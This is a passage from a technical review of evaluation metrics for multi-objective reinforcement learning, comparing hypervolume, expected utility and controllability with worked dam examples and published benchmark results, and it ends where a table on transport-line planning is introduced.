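But hypervolume also requires the targets to be spread evenly over the box, which is much harder to defend. Even if the operator could choose from all five dam policies, 44% of the users would get nothing. Many of them have targets that no available policy comes close to meeting. A user with targets of 6.1 and 6 also gets nothing from (6, 6), the same as from a policy that scored (0, 0).

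The formula also requires users to know their targets when they choose. Suppose the operator must commit to one policy before the regulator announces the minimum levels, and all levels between 0 and 10 are equally likely. The best policy in B has a 36% chance of passing, compared with 32% for the best in C and 10% for the best in A. B is therefore the best set, although hypervolume ranks C first. C's score of 48 is relevant only if the operator can wait for the announcement and then switch to whichever policy passes.

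The objection is therefore correct that the algebra is no evidence about users. It applies equally to the assumption that users are linear with uniform weights, which is also untested until someone checks. The algebra does, however, give a planner assumptions to check. A planner can't easily say whether 48 square points are better than 36, but they can say whether the dam has to meet fixed minimum levels, which levels are plausible, and whether they will know those levels before choosing a policy.

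## Does a good set guarantee that each user gets the right policy?

Hypervolume and expected utility score the policies in a set, assuming that each user ends up with the one that suits them. Many recent methods instead train a *preference-conditioned policy*, a single network that takes the user's weights on the objectives as input. Rather than choosing from a set, the user gets whatever behaviour the network produces for those weights. To evaluate such a network, researchers usually run it with many weights and treat the resulting value vectors as a policy set. This set does not record which weights produced which vector.

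### Two quantities with one name

The expected utility metric described earlier gives each user the best policy in the set, so we can call it *best-choice utility*. *Returned-policy utility* instead gives each user the policy that the network returns for their own weights. If v(w) is the value vector that the network delivers when its input is w, and w · v(w) is the weighted sum of its scores, returned-policy utility is

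average over w of [w · v(w)]

It can't exceed best-choice utility, because a user's own setting is one of the settings they could choose from.

Suppose a network has learned both policies in A but always returns the one that is worse for the user. Users with a weight w above 0.5 on supply get (1, 10), which is worth 10 − 9w to them. Their weights average 0.75, so their average utility is 3.25, and by symmetry the other users have the same average. The hypervolume is still 19 and the best-choice utility is still 7.75, but the returned-policy utility is 3.25. A network that ignored the weights and always returned (10, 1) would give users an average utility of 5.5.

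Mistakes do more harm when the policies in a set are further apart. The same mix-up lowers C from 7 to 5 and cannot happen in B. If a network gives a random sixth of users the wrong policy from A, A no longer scores higher than C does without mistakes.

Papers call both quantities expected utility. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define it using the best policy in the set for each user, and warn that this value may be higher than what a preference-conditioned network achieves. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and *One Policy, Many Styles* define it using the returned policy. *One Policy, Many Styles* cites de las Heras Molins and colleagues for its definition, although theirs uses the best policy.

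Researchers can assume that each user gets the best policy in the set without noticing, because the assumption can be built into their software. The expected utility function in MORL-Baselines has no input for which value vector belongs to which weights, so it can only use the best value vector in the set for each weight vector. The library also has a function that runs the policy for one given weight vector, as MORL-Baselines' *Evaluations* documents, but its standard logging function computes expected utility from the set.

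### Agents that ignore the dial

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual metrics can detect a network that ignores the user. They trained a preference-conditioned agent on three games and compared it with two agents that do not receive preference weights, one of which was trained with PPO, a standard single-objective method. They ran each agent in 30 batches of episodes, giving the conditioned agent a different weight vector in each batch.

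In MOBA, a team battle game, the PPO agent had a hypervolume of 1.33 and a best-choice utility of 2.31, compared with 0.37 and 1.69 for the conditioned agent. The PPO agent also led on both metrics in Snake, but by smaller margins. Tetris was the only game where the conditioned agent led on both.

The researchers propose measuring *controllability*, the degree to which changing the weights changes behaviour as intended. For each objective, they compute the rank correlation between its weight and its return, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return and −1 if it always brings a lower one. In Tetris, the conditioned agent's correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, they ranged from 0.96 for one objective to −0.66 for another, so a user who raised the weight on the latter tended to get a lower return on it.

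These results show that hypervolume and best-choice utility don't measure controllability, but not that users would be better off with the controllable agent. In MOBA, the PPO agent's returns hardly varied between batches, so its returned-policy utility must be close to 2.31, while the conditioned agent's can't exceed 1.69. The PPO agent didn't respond to the weights, but it played so much better that users would still get more utility from it. Likewise, a dam network that always returns (6, 6) has no controllability but gives every linear user a utility of 6, while one that correctly switches between (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives them 2.5 on average.

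### When training narrows the range of policies

A network can also fail by losing good policies. This can happen with *hindsight relabelling*, a technique for getting more use out of training data. Many methods store each step the agent takes, along with the weights it was asked to follow, and train on these records repeatedly. Relabelling replaces those weights with the trade-off the agent actually achieved.

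The idea comes from training robots to reach goals. If a robot misses its target and ends up elsewhere, the method treats that place as the goal, and the run becomes a valid example of how to get there. The analogy is weaker for weights. A dam policy that earns (8, 4) would be relabelled with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but a user with those weights gets 6.67 from (8, 4) and 7 from (10, 1), so the run is not an example of what that user wants.

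In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) added relabelled records to an existing method, CAPQL, and tested it on six simulated robots. Relabelling improved hypervolume on five robots and expected utility on four. On the humanoid robot, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, expected utility barely changed (1,617 without relabelling, 1,603 with), but hypervolume fell from 8.72 million to 5.99 million. Shianifar and colleagues attribute the lower hypervolume to plain CAPQL having reached further towards one extreme of the front.

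*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger test with mostly bad results. The researchers tested four algorithms (CAPQL, GPI-PD and two hybrids of them) on nine simulated control tasks. They trained nearly all of the 36 combinations at least 16 times with and without relabelling.

They first found that the standard procedure sets negative returns to zero before turning them into weights, so an objective that is always negative, such as energy cost, never gets any weight. This flaw corrupted 86–100% of the new labels on the four tasks with such an objective. Rescaling each objective to its own range fixed the problem and, on one of these tasks, eliminated the harm.

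Even with the corrected procedure, relabelling did harm in 19 of the 36 settings, helped in one and made no clear difference in 16. The table shows some of the effects on expected utility as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across training runs. The last column shows a milder version that the researchers propose, in which the new weights are three quarters the requested weights and one quarter the achieved trade-off.

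| Algorithm and task | Full relabelling | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| GPI-PD, half-cheetah | −4.03 | −0.51 |
| CAPQL, hopper (two objectives) | −3.48 | −0.35 |
| GPI-PD, swimmer | −2.87 | +0.51 |
| CAPQL, humanoid | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| GPI-PD, ant | +1.03 | **+2.42** |

The researchers conclude that the harm arises because the critic, the part of the network that predicts future returns, learns the narrow range of trade-offs the agent achieves and neglects the rest. They call this *preference coverage collapse*. Noisy labels do not explain the harm. Using the trade-off over the rest of the run, which is much less noisy than that of a single step, recovered only 7% of the loss. The critic also made smaller errors on relabelled records than on the originals in 34 of the 36 settings.

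They measure it in two ways. *Effective coverage* is the number of different policies that users would choose, adjusted for how evenly users are spread among them. *Abandoned preference mass* is the share of weights for which the best policy in the set gives less than 90% of the utility available without relabelling. Suppose a dam network had learned both policies in A but came to return only (10, 1). Effective coverage would fall from 2 to 1, and the abandoned share would be 47%, because users with a weight below 0.47 on supply would lose more than a tenth of their utility.

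In the harmed settings, relabelling abandoned an average of 69% of the weights, compared with only 6% for the milder version. The abandoned share tracked the harm closely, with a rank correlation of −0.73. However, both quantities measure lost utility, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure restates the harm instead of independently explaining it. Varying the proportion of relabelled records provides better evidence. For CAPQL on the two-objective hopper, relabelling a quarter or half of the records did no harm, but d was −0.49 at three quarters and −3.48 when all were relabelled. Apparently, a minority of records with the original weights is enough to preserve the range.

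This may also explain why Shianifar and colleagues saw gains with the same algorithm on the same robot. They kept the original records and used relabelled ones for 30% to 70% of each training batch. Some of their new weights were also random variations on the requested ones, much like those in the milder version.

It is unclear whether hypervolume would show the same pattern as expected utility, because the larger study gives effect sizes only for expected utility. The researchers treat hypervolume as secondary because it depends on the reference point. In principle, both metrics should fall when a set collapses. If only (10, 1) remains in A, hypervolume falls from 19 to 10 and best-choice utility from 7.75 to 5.5. But the half-cheetah result of Shianifar and colleagues shows that the two metrics can change by very different amounts.

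It is also unclear which expected utility the study measured. Its formula uses the policy returned for each user, but the researchers describe their two coverage measures as based on "the same realised fronts as EUM", which suggests that EUM uses the best policy in the set for each user. If so, the results show that relabelling removes good policies, but not whether users get the right one of those that remain.

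### GraphAllocBench

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark that simulates a city dividing resources such as water and labour among competing demands. They argue that an agent can achieve a high hypervolume by returning excellent policies for some weights, even if it is unreliable for others. The bad policies don't lower the hypervolume because better ones dominate them.

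They therefore add two scores. The *proportion of non-dominated solutions* (PNDS) is the share of value vectors, returned over an evenly spaced grid of weights, that no other returned vector dominates. Suppose a dam network returns (8, 4) for three weight settings, (4, 8) for three and (3, 3) for four. Its hypervolume is 48, the same as for C, but its PNDS is 0.6.

The *ordering score* measures whether the network's return on an objective rises with the weight on that objective. The researchers raise the weight from 0 to 1 in steps, record the return at each step, and compute the rank correlation between this sequence and the same returns sorted from lowest to highest. They rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1 and average it over objectives and repetitions. The network that mixes up the policies in A scores 0, and one that matches them to the weights correctly scores 1. PNDS is the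 same for both networks, because neither policy dominates the other.

The table shows three problems on which the scores and hypervolume diverge. PSL and PCPL-PPO are preference-conditioned methods. Problem 6c has 100 demands and 100 resources, and for it the table compares a graph network, which processes the links between demands and resources, with an ordinary network. Hypervolume is given as a share of the ideal value for the first two problems and as a raw number for the third.

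| Problem | Method | Hypervolume | PNDS | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5c | PSL | **0.924** | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 5c | PCPL-PPO | 0.898 | **0.86** | **0.92** |
| 4a | PSL | **0.994** | 0.22 | **0.98** |
| 4a | PCPL-PPO | 0.835 | **0.30** | 0.86 |
| 6c | Graph network | **33.7 million** | **0.15** | 0.54 |
| 6c | Ordinary network | 7.9 million | 0.13 | **0.82** |

On Problem 5c, the difference in hypervolume is well within the variation between training runs, while PCPL-PPO is clearly better on the other two scores. On Problem 4a, PSL came close to the ideal hypervolume and followed the dial almost perfectly, yet nearly four fifths of its policies were dominated by others it returned. Jiang and colleagues cite Problems 3a and 3b as further cases of high coverage with few non-dominated policies, but these are less convincing because PSL reached only 0.58 and 0.20 of the ideal hypervolume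 there, less than PCPL-PPO.

Problem 6c is the hardest to judge. A network whose returns varied at random would score about 0.5 on ordering, so the graph network's 0.54 is poor. But its hypervolume is more than four times as high. With five objectives, this corresponds to a policy about 34% better on each. Users may well prefer a much better policy that hardly responds to them to a worse one that does.

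The ordering score can't settle this because it ignores the size of the returns. Jiang and colleagues consider that an advantage, since expected utility depends on units and on the assumed utility function. PNDS can't settle it either, because a network that always returns the same mediocre policy scores a perfect 1. Returned-policy utility would at least measure the combined effect of policy quality and assignment errors.

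### Walking styles

*One Policy, Many Styles* does report returned-policy utility for simulated humanoid robots whose users can adjust five aspects of walking, such as arm swing and energy use. It tests at what stage of training to combine the five objectives. *Reward-level* aggregation adds up the weighted rewards at the start. *Advantage-level* aggregation first estimates, separately for each objective, how much better an action is than expected, and then combines the estimates. *Loss-level* aggregation computes a separate training loss for each objective before combining them.

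The researchers trained each version three times in two software frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit. In MimicKit, they tested walking in a fixed direction and in changing directions.

| Test | Metric | Reward-level | Advantage-level | Loss-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Hypervolume | **0.316** | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| | Returned-policy utility | **0.763** | 0.568 | 0.572 |
| MimicKit, fixed direction | Hypervolume | 0.238 | **0.298** | 0.290 |
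| | Returned-policy utility | 0.769 | **0.776** | 0.771 |
| MimicKit, changing direction | Hypervolume | 0.178 | 0.199 | **0.201** |
| | Returned-policy utility | 0.728 | **0.732** | 0.731 |

In ProtoMotions, reward-level aggregation scored clearly higher on both metrics. A fourth version, which removes conflicts between the objectives' training signals before combining them, scored 0.104 and 0.558, about the same as the two later stages. In MimicKit, combining the objectives later gave a higher hypervolume, by 25% in the fixed-direction test, but utility differed by less than 1%, about as much as it varied between training runs. The two metrics therefore rank the options in largely the same order but give different indications of whether the choice matters much to users.

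A policy that ignores the weights can still have a high hypervolume. In ProtoMotions, such a policy would have a hypervolume of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if it scored 0.8 on every objective. That is more than any version in the table, and its returned-policy utility, 0.8, would also be the highest. The researchers also took the ProtoMotions hypervolumes as a sign that all versions respond to the weights, because they reasoned that an unresponsive policy would score about 0.5 on every objective and have a hypervolume of only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

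Their direct tests are better evidence. The researchers raised one weight at a time and checked whether a higher weight brought a higher return. In ProtoMotions, it did for 79–85% of all pairs of settings, depending on the version. They also computed *selectivity*, which compares how much an objective responds to its own weight with how much the others change. Selectivity was lowest for reward-level aggregation in both frameworks, which they interpret as less precise control.

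That interpretation is open to doubt when objectives conflict. A network that always returns the right policy in A gains 9 points of supply and loses 9 of flood safety when the user raises the weight on supply, so its selectivity is only 1. Because the weights add up to 1, raising one lowers the others, so the user is asking for some loss on the other objectives.

### Choosing from a list or setting a dial

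Best-choice utility is the relevant quantity when users can see the value vectors and pick one. If a dam operator can choose from a list of both policies in A, it doesn't matter which weights the network associates with them. Choosing from a list also helps users whose preferences are not linear. Someone who judges a policy by the smaller of its two scores can pick (6, 6) without expressing that preference as a pair of weights.

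Engineers can sometimes replace a network that takes weights as input with a list of tested settings. They run the network with many weights, record the returns, and then give each user the setting whose recorded returns score highest under that user's weights. This would fully fix the network that mixes up the policies in A. But it requires enough test runs to measure the returns reliably, and the records go out of date if the environment changes. The number of settings to test also grows quickly with the number of objectives.

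If users only set their preferences and accept the policy the network returns, returned-policy utility is the better measure, because a good policy doesn't help a user who never receives it. Calculating it still requires knowing which utility function the preference settings represent. Jiang and colleagues trained PCPL-PPO with a non-linear utility function, so scoring its policies by weighted sums would partly penalise it for optimising that function.

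Controllability matters in its own right when users can watch the agent and adjust the weights as they go. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris to reward only rotating pieces, and after a short delay the agent rotated them much more often. For such users, a weight whose effect is consistently wrong may be less of a problem than one whose effect is unpredictable. In Snake, they could learn to lower the weight that works in reverse. In MOBA, the correlation for one objective was only 0.06, so neither raising nor lowering that weight would reliably help.

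## Where have published results shown the metrics disagreeing?

Two metrics can rank methods differently, or rank them the same way but show a much larger gap on one metric than on the other. Differences in ranking matter more because they change which method a reader would choose. Differences in the size of the gap arise easily because a percentage depends on where the metric's scale has its zero.

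### An expected utility that almost doubled

The best-known disagreement about size comes from the dam experiment of Hayes and colleagues. They trained policies with an evolution strategy, which samples policies from a probability distribution over the settings of a small neural network and shifts the distribution towards those that do well. A policy did well if few others dominated it and it lay far from its neighbours. Training ran for 30 iterations with 50 policies each, and every policy ran ten times.

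After each iteration, Hayes and colleagues computed hypervolume, measured from the worst return found in all of training, and expected utility over linear utility functions with uniformly distributed weights. The two metrics followed similar trends and levelled off after about 15 iterations. At iteration 7, however, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. They conclude that a gain in hypervolume accompanies an improvement in the set but does not reflect the user's utility.

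The two percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the percentage change in expected utility depends on where zero is set on the scoring scale. Suppose a method for the invented dam improves from B to C. Hypervolume rises by a third, from 36 to 48, and expected utility rises by a sixth, from 6 to 7. If every score and the reference point were 5 points lower, the improvement would be the same for every user and hypervolume would still rise from 36 to 48, but expected utility would double, from 1 to 2.

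Zero points are a problem in this experiment because the returns are negative. Hayes and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same dam, and most of its policies earned about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water demand. A negative utility gets worse when it doubles, so "almost doubled" presumably means that a loss nearly halved. The percentage for hypervolume is just as unreliable, because one very bad policy early in training can push the reference point far away, which makes any percentage gain smaller. Measured from (−10, −10), the step from B to C raises hypervolume by 20% instead of 33%.

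Both metrics improved in the experiment, on scales with unrelated zeros. Hayes and colleagues may still be right that hypervolume is a poor guide to utility, but better evidence would be a case where the two metrics rank two sets of policies in opposite orders.

### Minecart

One example comes from Minecart, a standard test problem in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel. The first version of *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* compares D³PO with three earlier methods there, using five training runs for each method. D³PO trains one preference-conditioned policy, while C-MORL, one of the earlier methods, trains many separate policies.

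D³PO has the highest hypervolume, followed by C-MORL and GPI-LS, but the order of these three methods is reversed for expected utility. The fourth method, PCN, is last on both metrics, with a hypervolume of 532 and an expected utility of 0.15. The best method also differs between the metrics on three of the paper's eight other problems.

| Problem | Metric | GPI-LS | C-MORL | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
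| Minecart | Hypervolume (hundreds) | 6.05 ± 0.37 | 6.77 ± 0.88 | **7.39 ± 0.08** |
| | Expected utility (tenths) | **2.29 ± 0.32** | 2.12 ± 0.66 | 1.90 ± 0.06 |
| Ant, three objectives | Hypervolume (tens of millions) | 0.55 ± 0.81 | 2.61 ± 0.26 | **2.68 ± 0.21** |
| | Expected utility (hundreds) | **2.41 ± 0.20** | 2.06 ± 0.14 | 1.99 ± 0.08 |
| Ant, two objectives | Hypervolume (hundred thousands) | 1.17 ± 0.25 | 1.31 ± 0.16 | **1.91 ± 0.18** |
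| | Expected utility (hundreds) | **4.28 ± 0.19** | 2.50 ± 0.25 | 3.14 ± 0.21 |
| Fruit Tree | Hypervolume (ten thousands) | **3.57 ± 0.05** | 3.52 ± 0.12 | 3.42 ± 0.07 |
| | Expected utility | 6.15 ± 0.00 | **6.53 ± 0.08** | 4.62 ± 0.02 |

In the Minecart reversal, only D³PO's hypervolume lead over GPI-LS is clearly larger than the noise. If the spreads are standard deviations, that lead is about eight times its standard error. GPI-LS's lead in expected utility is 2.7 times its standard error, which is borderline with five runs per method. C-MORL does not clearly differ from either method on either metric.

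One explanation is the reference point, which is −1 for each ore but −200 for fuel. One more unit of fuel therefore shrinks a policy's box by only about half a per cent. For a user with equal weights, the same unit lowers utility by a third of a point, which is more than the expected utility of any method in the comparison.

Two invented carts show how this can reverse a ranking. The first collects 0.5 of each ore and uses 1 unit of fuel, and the second collects 0.4 of each and uses 0.5 units. The second cart has the higher expected utility, 0.1 against 0, but the lower hypervolume, 391 against 448. If we move the reference point for fuel from −200 to −2, the second cart also has the higher hypervolume, 2.94 against 2.25.

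Another explanation is that D³PO's network learned good policies but does not always return the right one for the given weights. Such mistakes would lower the paper's expected utility, which is calculated from the policies the network returns, but not its hypervolume. D³PO's training also pushes the network to behave differently whenever the weights differ, which the paper acknowledges can be counterproductive where many weights share the same best policy. Both explanations fit the Minecart scores. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to publish each value vector with the weights that produced it.

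### Ant and Fruit Tree

The metrics disagree most on the three-objective Ant task, where GPI-LS has the lowest hypervolume of the five methods tested but the highest expected utility. The robot in this task is rewarded for speed in two directions and penalized for the effort of its joints.

The reference point is the most likely cause here. It lies at −100 on every objective, so a policy that loses more than 100 points for effort adds nothing to hypervolume. The penalty at each step is twice the sum of the squared joint torques. With eight joints and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a steady torque of 0.25 at every joint is enough to reach −100 over a long run. A fast but wasteful policy with returns of (900, 0, −150) would give users with linear utilities 250 on average but add nothing to hypervolume. The spread of GPI-LS's hypervolume also supports this explanation. Its standard deviation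 is 0.81 around an average of 0.55, and since hypervolume can't be negative, the runs must have been very uneven. Some may have had almost no policies above the reference point.

The results on the two-objective Ant task are harder to interpret. Two specialists with returns of (573, −7) and (−7, 573) would have almost exactly the hypervolume and expected utility reported for GPI-LS, which would make this a case like A against C. But according to the paper, D³PO found specialists here and the other methods missed them. The paper also prints D³PO's 3.14 in bold as the best expected utility, although 4.28 is higher. One of the printed figures may be wrong.

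On Fruit Tree, the hypervolumes of GPI-LS and C-MORL differ by less than the variation between runs, so the change of leader means little. D³PO shows a larger disagreement, with a hypervolume 4% below that of GPI-LS but an expected utility 25% below. The paper attributes this to D³PO filling in the middle of a non-convex front while GPI-LS finds a few extreme policies. Compromise policies in a concave region can explain why D³PO's hypervolume is nearly as high as the others', but not why its expected utility is low, because adding them does no harm to a user who gets the best policy in the set. D³PO must either lack the policies that users with linear utilities want or fail to return them. The second is plausible because, according to the paper, many weights share a best policy in problems like Fruit Tree.

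All these figures come from the paper's first version. They differ from the revised results for Building-9d and Ant given earlier, so the number of reversals may differ in the revised tables. The paper's significance tests compare D³PO only with C-MORL, and only on six problems, which do not include Minecart or Fruit Tree. The lead of GPI-LS in expected utility was therefore not tested for significance.

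### Average ranks over eight tasks

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) compares its method, CMDPI, with earlier ones on eight tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a software library of test problems. The paper reports that CMDPI had the best average hypervolume rank and "strong expected-utility performance". Wizwand's *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning on MO-Gymnasium 8 discrete-action tasks* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists the scores with no explanation of what they measure.

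| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | **1.75** | **3.12** |
| PCSAC | 3 | 3.5 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.5 |
| Linear scalarisation | 4.25 | 3.88 |

The numbers in both columns must be average ranks, because each column adds up to 21, apart from rounding, as the ranks of six methods do (1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21). Lower is therefore better, and reading the numbers as hypervolumes would reverse the order of the methods.

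CMDPI ranks first on both metrics, but its lead is clearer on hypervolume than on expected utility. If the six methods were equally good, each would be expected to have an average rank of 3.5, and every method's average rank on expected utility is within 0.4 of that. A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than chance would produce, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for hypervolume and 0.98 for expected utility, so the eight tasks give practically no evidence that any method is better than another on expected utility.

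This may be partly because CMDPI trains with a non-linear utility function to reach the whole Pareto front. Kubo and colleagues explain that the attainable value vectors form a convex shape with flat faces if policies can choose actions at random and the problem has finitely many states and actions. Weighted sums tend to find the corners of this shape, while CMDPI also finds points on the faces between them. Such points, like (6, 6) between the two policies in C, raise hypervolume but do not benefit any user with a linear utility function. A method can therefore lead only in hypervolume even if the front has no concave regions.

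Ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. A method that loses narrowly on seven tasks and wins by a wide margin on the eighth has a poor average rank but may have the best average utility.

### Comparisons without clear reversals

In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) simulated the heating and cooling of buildings, with comfort and energy cost as the objectives. They trained C-MORL either on one fixed building or on a mixture of buildings with different insulation, then tested both versions on five buildings and averaged the results over five runs.

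Hypervolume and expected utility never disagree about which version is better. The same version scores higher on both for three buildings, and expected utility is tied on the other two. But this is weak evidence that the metrics generally agree, because the versions differ by at most 1.2% in hypervolume and 0.3% in expected utility, both close to the variation between runs.

The third test building looks harder, relative to the first, when measured by hypervolume than by expected utility. For the version trained on a fixed building, hypervolume is 9% lower on the third building than on the first, while expected utility is only 2% lower. If the scores on both objectives fell by 2%, hypervolume would fall by only about 4%, so the rest of the drop must come from something else, such as a larger loss on one objective or at one end of the front.

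Liu and colleagues also tested one agent in six climates, and both metrics ranked the climates identically. This ranking compares environments rather than methods. A mild climate can improve every policy at once, in which case the metrics must agree.

*Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (Hernández and Santana, 2025) shows how hypervolume compares with distance metrics and with the utility of a single user, though it does not report expected utility. Hernández and Santana tested evolutionary algorithms on simulated robots, pooled the results of all the algorithms into a reference front, and computed two distances. *Generational distance* is how far a set's policies lie from the reference front on average, and *inverted generational distance* is how far points on the reference front lie from the nearest policy in the set.

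Their tables for two robots cover 11 configurations with different network sizes and lengths of training. In eight of them, the algorithm with the highest hypervolume also has the best inverted generational distance. In the other three, the leading algorithms are so close on both metrics that noise is enough to explain the disagreement. For example, in one half-cheetah configuration, SPEA2 leads NSGA2 in hypervolume by 0.512 to 0.502, with standard deviations of 0.044 and 0.048.

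Across the two-objective problems, particle swarm optimisation (PSO) ranks first in generational distance, while NSGA2 and SPEA2 lead in hypervolume. PSO looked for a single policy with the highest equally weighted sum of returns. A set crowded into one small part of the front can have an excellent generational distance because the metric doesn't penalise the set for missing the rest.

PSO and a genetic algorithm, both trained on the sum of the objectives, did best on that sum for the hopper and the half-cheetah. The sum is proportional to the utility of a linear user with equal weights, so they were better for that user despite their lower hypervolume. The difference is not due to the reference point or noise. Hernández and Santana trained some algorithms to serve one user and others to cover the front, and each kind did well at its own task.

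### Earlier evidence from evolutionary optimisation

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation have studied agreement between metrics more systematically, by scoring many sets with several metrics and comparing the rankings. *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (2020) summarises this work. In 2014, a group led by Jiang (not the Jiang behind GraphAllocBench) compared six metrics on fronts of different shapes. Hypervolume and inverted generational distance agreed on convex fronts, where weighted sums can find every trade-off, but disagreed on concave ones.

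Liefooghe and Derbel (2016) compared metrics on sets found by random search and by NSGA2, for problems with two and three objectives. Hypervolume ranked the sets much as the original R2 metric and a close variant did. The ε-metric, which measures a set's largest shortfall from the reference front, often ranked them differently. Wessing and Naujoks had also found hypervolume highly consistent with R2, for randomly generated sets on problems with two and three objectives.

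These results support hypervolume only if users value compromises, as the users in R2 do. Most reinforcement learning papers report expected utility over users with linear utilities, and the studies do not show that hypervolume agrees with that metric.

A calculation suggests that the front's shape matters there too. Suppose a method may return two mirrored policies, (a, b) and (b, a), with a larger than b. Their hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 2ab − b², and their expected utility with uniform weights is (3a + b)/4.

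| Front | Best pair for | Policies | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, a + b = 12 | Hypervolume | (8, 4), (4, 8) | 48 | 7 |
| | Expected utility | (12, 0), (0, 12) | 0 | 9 |
| Bulging outwards, a² + b² = 100 | Hypervolume | (8.5, 5.3), (5.3, 8.5) | 61.8 | 7.7 |
| | Expected utility | (9.5, 3.2), (3.2, 9.5) | 50 | 7.9 |

On the straight front, the pair that is best for linear users has zero hypervolume. On the front that bulges outwards, choosing the pair with the highest hypervolume leaves linear users only 3% worse off. The best pair still depends on the metric, but using the wrong metric leads to a much smaller loss than on the straight front. On a front that bends inwards, linear users again prefer the two ends.

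There is less evidence on how the number of objectives affects agreement between metrics. Both studies that found hypervolume consistent with R2 used at most three objectives. Another study used up to ten, but it examined distance and approximation metrics, mainly to see which respect Pareto dominance. These studies don't show whether hypervolume and expected utility agree less often on a problem with nine objectives, such as Building-9d, than on one with two.

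### What the counts can't show

The first version of the D³PO paper reports both hypervolume and expected utility for competing methods on nine problems, and the best method differs between the two metrics on four of them, compared with none of five in *BEAVER*. These counts don't estimate how often the metrics disagree in general, because reversals like the one on Minecart attract attention and nobody has drawn a random sample of published comparisons.

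The four reversals are also not independent, because they come from one paper and involve the same three methods. GPI-LS has the highest expected utility in three of them, so if the paper ran or scored GPI-LS in an unusual way, that one decision could have produced all three. *BEAVER* compared only two versions of one method, which gives the metrics far fewer chances to disagree about which is best than a comparison of five.

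Noise can raise or lower such counts. If five methods were equally good and the errors in the two metrics were unrelated, the metrics would pick different winners four times out of five. But researchers usually compute both metrics from the same training runs, so a lucky run raises both and can make them agree on a winner that isn't really better. To estimate how strongly the errors are linked, readers need both metrics for every run, not just average scores and spreads.

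None of these tables includes a welfare index. Of the published comparisons discussed so far, only the transport-planning experiments report Sen welfare alongside hypervolume and expected utility, so there is even less evidence on how often a welfare index would change the winner.

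## Why can a method win on a metric it was not designed for?

Michailidis and colleagues designed a method to find transport lines that serve different groups of residents equally. With many groups, it also beat a method designed to find the whole Pareto front, on both hypervolume and expected utility. No set can score higher on either metric than the complete Pareto front, but a method designed to find the front may fall short when training is short. A method with a narrower goal may then find a set that scores higher.

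In the dam example, all five policies on the front together have a hypervolume of 56, measured from (0, 0), and an expected utility of 7.8 over uniform linear users. The fairest policy, (6, 6), has a hypervolume of only 36 and an expected utility of 6 on its own. But if training ends when the broad method's policies earn only three quarters of the front's returns, its scores are 31.5 and 5.85, and a method that has fully learned (6, 6) beats it on both metrics.

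### How PCN and LCN learn

The broad method is *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (PCN). *Lorenz Conditioned Networks* (LCN), the fair method, is an adaptation of it. Both train a single network that takes as input the current state, the desired return on each objective and the desired number of steps. The network outputs a probability for each action. Training repeats three steps:

1. The network imitates stored runs. At each step of a run, it learns to choose the action the agent took there, given the return that the run went on to earn. A run that earned (8, 4) is therefore an example of how to earn (8, 4).
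2. The agent explores. The method picks one of the best stored returns at random, raises it by a random amount and runs the network with this more ambitious goal.
3. The method stores the new runs and discards the least useful ones. It measures how far each run's return is from the nearest target and adds a penalty if the return is too close to others. The runs with the highest totals are the first to go.

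PCN uses as targets the stored returns that no other stored return Pareto-dominates. LCN chooses its targets by Lorenz dominance instead, a stricter test that favours returns that are more equal across objectives.

Suppose the stored runs for the dam have returns of (10, 1), (8, 4), (6, 6), (5, 5), (4, 8) and (1, 10). If we ignore the crowding penalty, PCN would discard (5, 5) first, because it is the only dominated return. LCN's only target is (6, 6). The distance to this target is 1.4 for (5, 5), 2.8 for (8, 4) and (4, 8), and 6.4 for the two specialists, (10, 1) and (1, 10). Of these five returns, LCN would therefore discard the specialists first and (5, 5) last.

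Michailidis and colleagues saw two problems with these targets. They shift whenever the agent finds a better run, which makes training unstable, and they can include very unequal returns. For example, if the stored returns are (8, 0) and (3, 4), LCN uses both as targets.

They therefore tested two variants that measure every run's distance to a single reference point. This point guides training and is unrelated to the reference point for hypervolume. *LCN-Redist* takes the stored return with the highest total and divides that total equally among the objectives, which turns (8, 0) into a target of (4, 4). *LCN-Mean* averages all returns that no other return Lorenz-dominates, which gives (5.5, 2).

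### The transport task

The agent plans a transport line by moving across a grid map of a city, one cell at a time, in any of eight directions. At each step, its reward is the additional share of each group's travel demand that the longer line satisfies.

The map of Xi'an has 841 cells and lines of 20 steps. Its travel demand comes from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month. Amsterdam has 1,645 smaller cells and lines of 10 steps. Phone data weren't available there, so the researchers estimated demand with a general formula for how people travel within cities.

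They compared PCN and LCN with GPI-LS, which trains a network on weighted sums of the objectives. They trained each method with five random seeds, for at most 30,000 steps per run, or about 1,500 complete lines in Xi'an. They did not test GPI-LS on more than six groups in Xi'an because its running time grew too quickly.

The table shows the normalised scores for Xi'an with two to ten groups.

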